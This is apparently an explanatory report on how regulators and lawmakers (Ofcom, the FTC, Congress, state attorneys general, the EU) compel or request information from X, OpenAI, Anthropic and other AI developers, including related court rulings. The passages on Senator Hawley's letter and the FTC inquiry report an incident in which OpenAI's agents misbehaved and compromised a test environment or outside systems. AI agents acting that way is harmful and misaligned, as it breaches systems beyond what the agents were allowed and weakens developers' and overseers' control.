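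In January X could choose which of its safety measures to describe, but after the binding requests it had to answer Ofcom's questions accurately, completely and on time, or expect a fine. Ofcom could also demand documents that X would otherwise not have to share. For example, X must assess the risk of illegal content on its service, but a company need not hand over its assessment unless Ofcom formally asks for it, according to Ofcom's reply to another request, *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

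Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) describes evidence that, in certain conditions, users who had not proved their age could still see pornography behind X's age gate. This fault had little to do with Grok, and the reports that prompted the investigation had not mentioned it. X fixed it once Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about children's access to pornography, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

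A regulator can also use a specific demand to get information that a routine mandatory report leaves out. European Union law requires X to report every year on the risks of its service. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. X had decided what its reports should cover, but a regulator can ask about Grok by name in a binding request.

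But legal powers did not settle the matter quickly, and they covered only part of it. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act generally covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with each other, searches the web or can produce pornography. Images that the standalone Grok service made for a single user mostly fell outside these categories.

There, Ofcom had to rely mainly on persuasion. It reported in October that xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, had blocked users of standalone Grok from making images of real people in revealing clothes. The company later also stopped British users from making or viewing pornographic images on standalone Grok. It is hard to say how much of this was due to persuasion, because the company was also facing investigations by the British data protection regulator and the European Commission, and Ofcom was considering a case over age checks on pornography,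 which the Act does cover.

### Challenging a binding request

A company can dispute a binding request too. In February 2026 Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and X separate notices requiring them to provide detailed figures on content moderation, such as how many posts they had removed and how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the notices in court. X called its notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and claimed complying would cost it millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*.

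The High Court dismissed the challenges on 30 October. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the judgment, explains that Ofcom decides what information it needs, and a court will interfere only if that decision was irrational. A notice must also be proportionate, which judges decide for themselves. The companies lost on this point because they had not shown how much the notices added to the costs of their existing duties.

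Ofcom can require a company to produce figures it has never calculated, or to let an official watch its systems remotely as they run, but it cannot demand legally privileged material. The commentary advises companies to tell Ofcom how burdensome a request would be, with real figures, before Ofcom finalises the notice. Ofcom had invited these companies to do so. An informal conversation still comes before the legal demand, and it may be the company's best chance to shape it.

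Enforcement is weaker against a company with little presence in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the provider of 4chan, an American web forum, £20,000 for ignoring two information requests, and added £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay.

### Senator Hawley's letter

Two American inquiries that became public in September 2026 rested on different powers. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, asked OpenAI to answer 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and provide documents by 1 October. He asked the company to disclose every incident since its founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

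Hawley called this an investigation, but the letter was an informal request. It carried more weight than Casar's because Hawley chairs a subcommittee, and Senate rules let subcommittees issue subpoenas. OpenAI's spokesperson responded publicly by pointing to the detailed report the company had already published, as Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* reported. Neither a fuller reply nor a subpoena appears to have become public since. Mother Jones doubted from the start that OpenAI would comply and saw the inquiry as a mild concession to public anger. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

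The letter also opened a factual dispute over Hawley's claim that OpenAI continued its tests although it knew its agents were misbehaving. He cited the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, but as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out, the investigators did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. OpenAI's own August report supports the claim better, since it acknowledges that some staff had seen the agents' notes by late May.

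Only OpenAI has the internal messages that would show who knew what. Hawley complained that the company had redacted important details about the main model in the attack, and that the outside investigators could not question that model themselves. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter from the same day with a similar complaint about limits on independent auditing. These objections are fair, but repeating them in letters won't get OpenAI to release the messages.

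### The FTC's demands

The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer of 2026. On 30 September, a senior official told Reuters that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs and concerned possible dangers to consumers (CNA, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*). On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*.

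The FTC is demanding documents on safety incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC could compare any advertising that called a company's agents safe with the alerts its staff were reading about those agents at the time. Engadget's report, which relies on an unnamed source, says the FTC plans to seek testimony from top executives and send demands to other organisations later. The FTC can question executives under oath itself, but it has no power to make the companies testify before Congress, contrary to what CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggested.

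The public has seen nothing that the two companies handed over, because the FTC must generally keep such material confidential while it investigates. The FTC may therefore learn a lot from the inquiry while Congress learns almost nothing, at least until the agency brings a case or closes the investigation.

California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. If their case is not dismissed, they will be able to demand documents through the court.

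A subpoena can also produce a partial answer. As of September, OpenAI had not given Alabama everything the state had subpoenaed, according to the lawyer quoted in *Katherine Robertson* (Knowles, 2026). Unlike Casar, Alabama can ask a judge to decide whether it is entitled to the rest.

### The powers behind a request

An official's question carries more weight when the company knows that a legal demand could follow. For frontier developers, these are the main ones:

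| Power | What it can obtain | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional subpoena | Documents and testimony on anything Congress could legislate about | The committee's own rules decide who must agree; enforcement is slow |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony | The FTC must be investigating a possible violation of laws it enforces |
| Section 6(b) of the FTC Act | Written reports about a company's business, with no suspected violation | Asking ten or more companies generally requires clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act |
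| Industrial survey under the Defense Production Act | Information on industry's capacity to support national defence | The government must first define the purpose and check that no agency already has adequate data; the power lapses unless Congress renews it |
| Article 91 of the EU AI Act | Documents the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else needed to judge compliance | It covers developers of general-purpose models on the EU market |

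A congressional subpoena can take most of a year to enforce. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site that it suspected of profiting from sex trafficking. He refused to comply, and the following March the Senate voted 96 to 0 to take him to court. A judge ordered him to comply in August. The documents showed that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove words suggesting that the people in them were children. The company would probably not have volunteered that information, so the subpoena was worth the wait. But the Senate rarely votes unanimously, and an inquiry into a fast-moving technology may not be able to wait ten months.

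Section 6(b) suits a government that wants to understand an industry. In January 2024 the FTC used it to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships in AI, and it published a staff report a year later. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), which concerned reports under this section, the Supreme Court said that an agency may demand information just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law, provided that the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

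The Defense Production Act less clearly covers such requests. Officials have used it to survey manufacturers about supply chains, but critics complained that President Biden stretched it when he ordered AI developers to share safety test results. No court settled the question before President Trump revoked the order.

Article 91 is the only one of these powers written with AI models in mind. If a developer's answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, including by accessing its source code. It is less clear whether the Act covers internal models, because its duties mostly apply to models that a company has put on the European market. A developer could argue that they don't apply to a research model it never intended to release, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack.

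### A request the company dares not refuse

A voluntary channel can also fail because a company feels unable to say no. For example, a defence official might call a developer about a contract renewal and, in the same call, ask to see what certain users have typed into its chatbot. The developer might hand over records that a judge would never have let the official demand, or tell the official what it thinks he wants to hear. The call may also leave no evidence of the request, whereas a subpoena creates a document that the company can challenge.

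American courts distinguish persuasion from coercion, mostly in cases about officials who wanted to suppress speech. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but one distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court ruled that the commission's actions were unconstitutional censorship, because the distributor's compliance was not really voluntary.

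National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer cut ties with the group. The Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but may not threaten them in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. To decide whether a message was a threat, courts look at its tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took it as a threat, and whether it mentioned bad consequences. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages, which limited the practical effect of the NRA's victory.

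Neither case directly protects a company from pressure to hand over information. A developer that sends a test report because it fears losing a contract has not lost its ability to speak. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech, but agencies routinely require factual reports from businesses, and Morton Salt shows how little justification they need.

The protection is stronger when an official uses a demand for information to punish speech. In 2023 the Texas attorney general demanded internal records from Media Matters, a campaign group that had published critical research about advertising on X. A federal appeals court upheld an order against him in 2025, finding that the demand was probably retaliation. A developer might likewise resist a demand that arrived just after its chief executive had criticised the administration, if it could show that the criticism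 had prompted the demand. It would have a much weaker case against an ordinary question from a powerful official who had made no threat.

Governments can reduce the problem without waiting for a court ruling. Officials can put each request in writing, state that answering is voluntary, and separate the staff who ask questions from those who award contracts. The British government's memorandum with Google DeepMind already includes a commitment to keep cooperation separate from contract decisions.

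### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's conflict with the US Defense Department tested whether a company will keep sharing information with one part of a government while it is in a dispute with another. The conflict was over how the department could use Claude, not over information sharing. In early 2026 the department wanted contract terms that allowed any lawful use, while Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

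The department argued that the law and elected officials should decide how the armed forces use their tools, and that a supplier that can veto a mission is itself a risk. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. When Anthropic held out, the president told agencies to stop using its products and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its public stance. In March a federal judge in California found that Anthropic was probably right and temporarily blocked the measures before her. Harris and Cho report that later rulings permanently blocked one key designation but left the department able to remove Claude from its own systems.

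Anthropic's testing agreement with the Commerce Department was still in force in May, while the lawsuits were under way. It also seems to have survived the export letter that the same department sent in June. Anthropic attended the August briefing on the pre-release framework, signed the Accord in September, and told the State Department about the visa applications in October.

Anthropic had its own reasons to keep cooperating. It wanted expert testing, and because the Pentagon had called it a risk, it could benefit from evidence that other officials trusted it. A court order also helped it continue, and a smaller developer might not have been able to afford to seek one. Because the agreement is unpublished, outsiders can see that it still exists but not whether Anthropic now sends fewer models or sends them later.

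Cooperation was probably easier because the people testing the models were not the people suing or punishing the company. That separation was never complete, because national security specialists from other agencies take part in the centre's work. It has also been weakening. The administration planned in October to move senior staff from the centre to the White House. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is responsible for the new system for developers to report breaches. Anthropic may soon have to decide how candid to be with an official it recently opposed in court.
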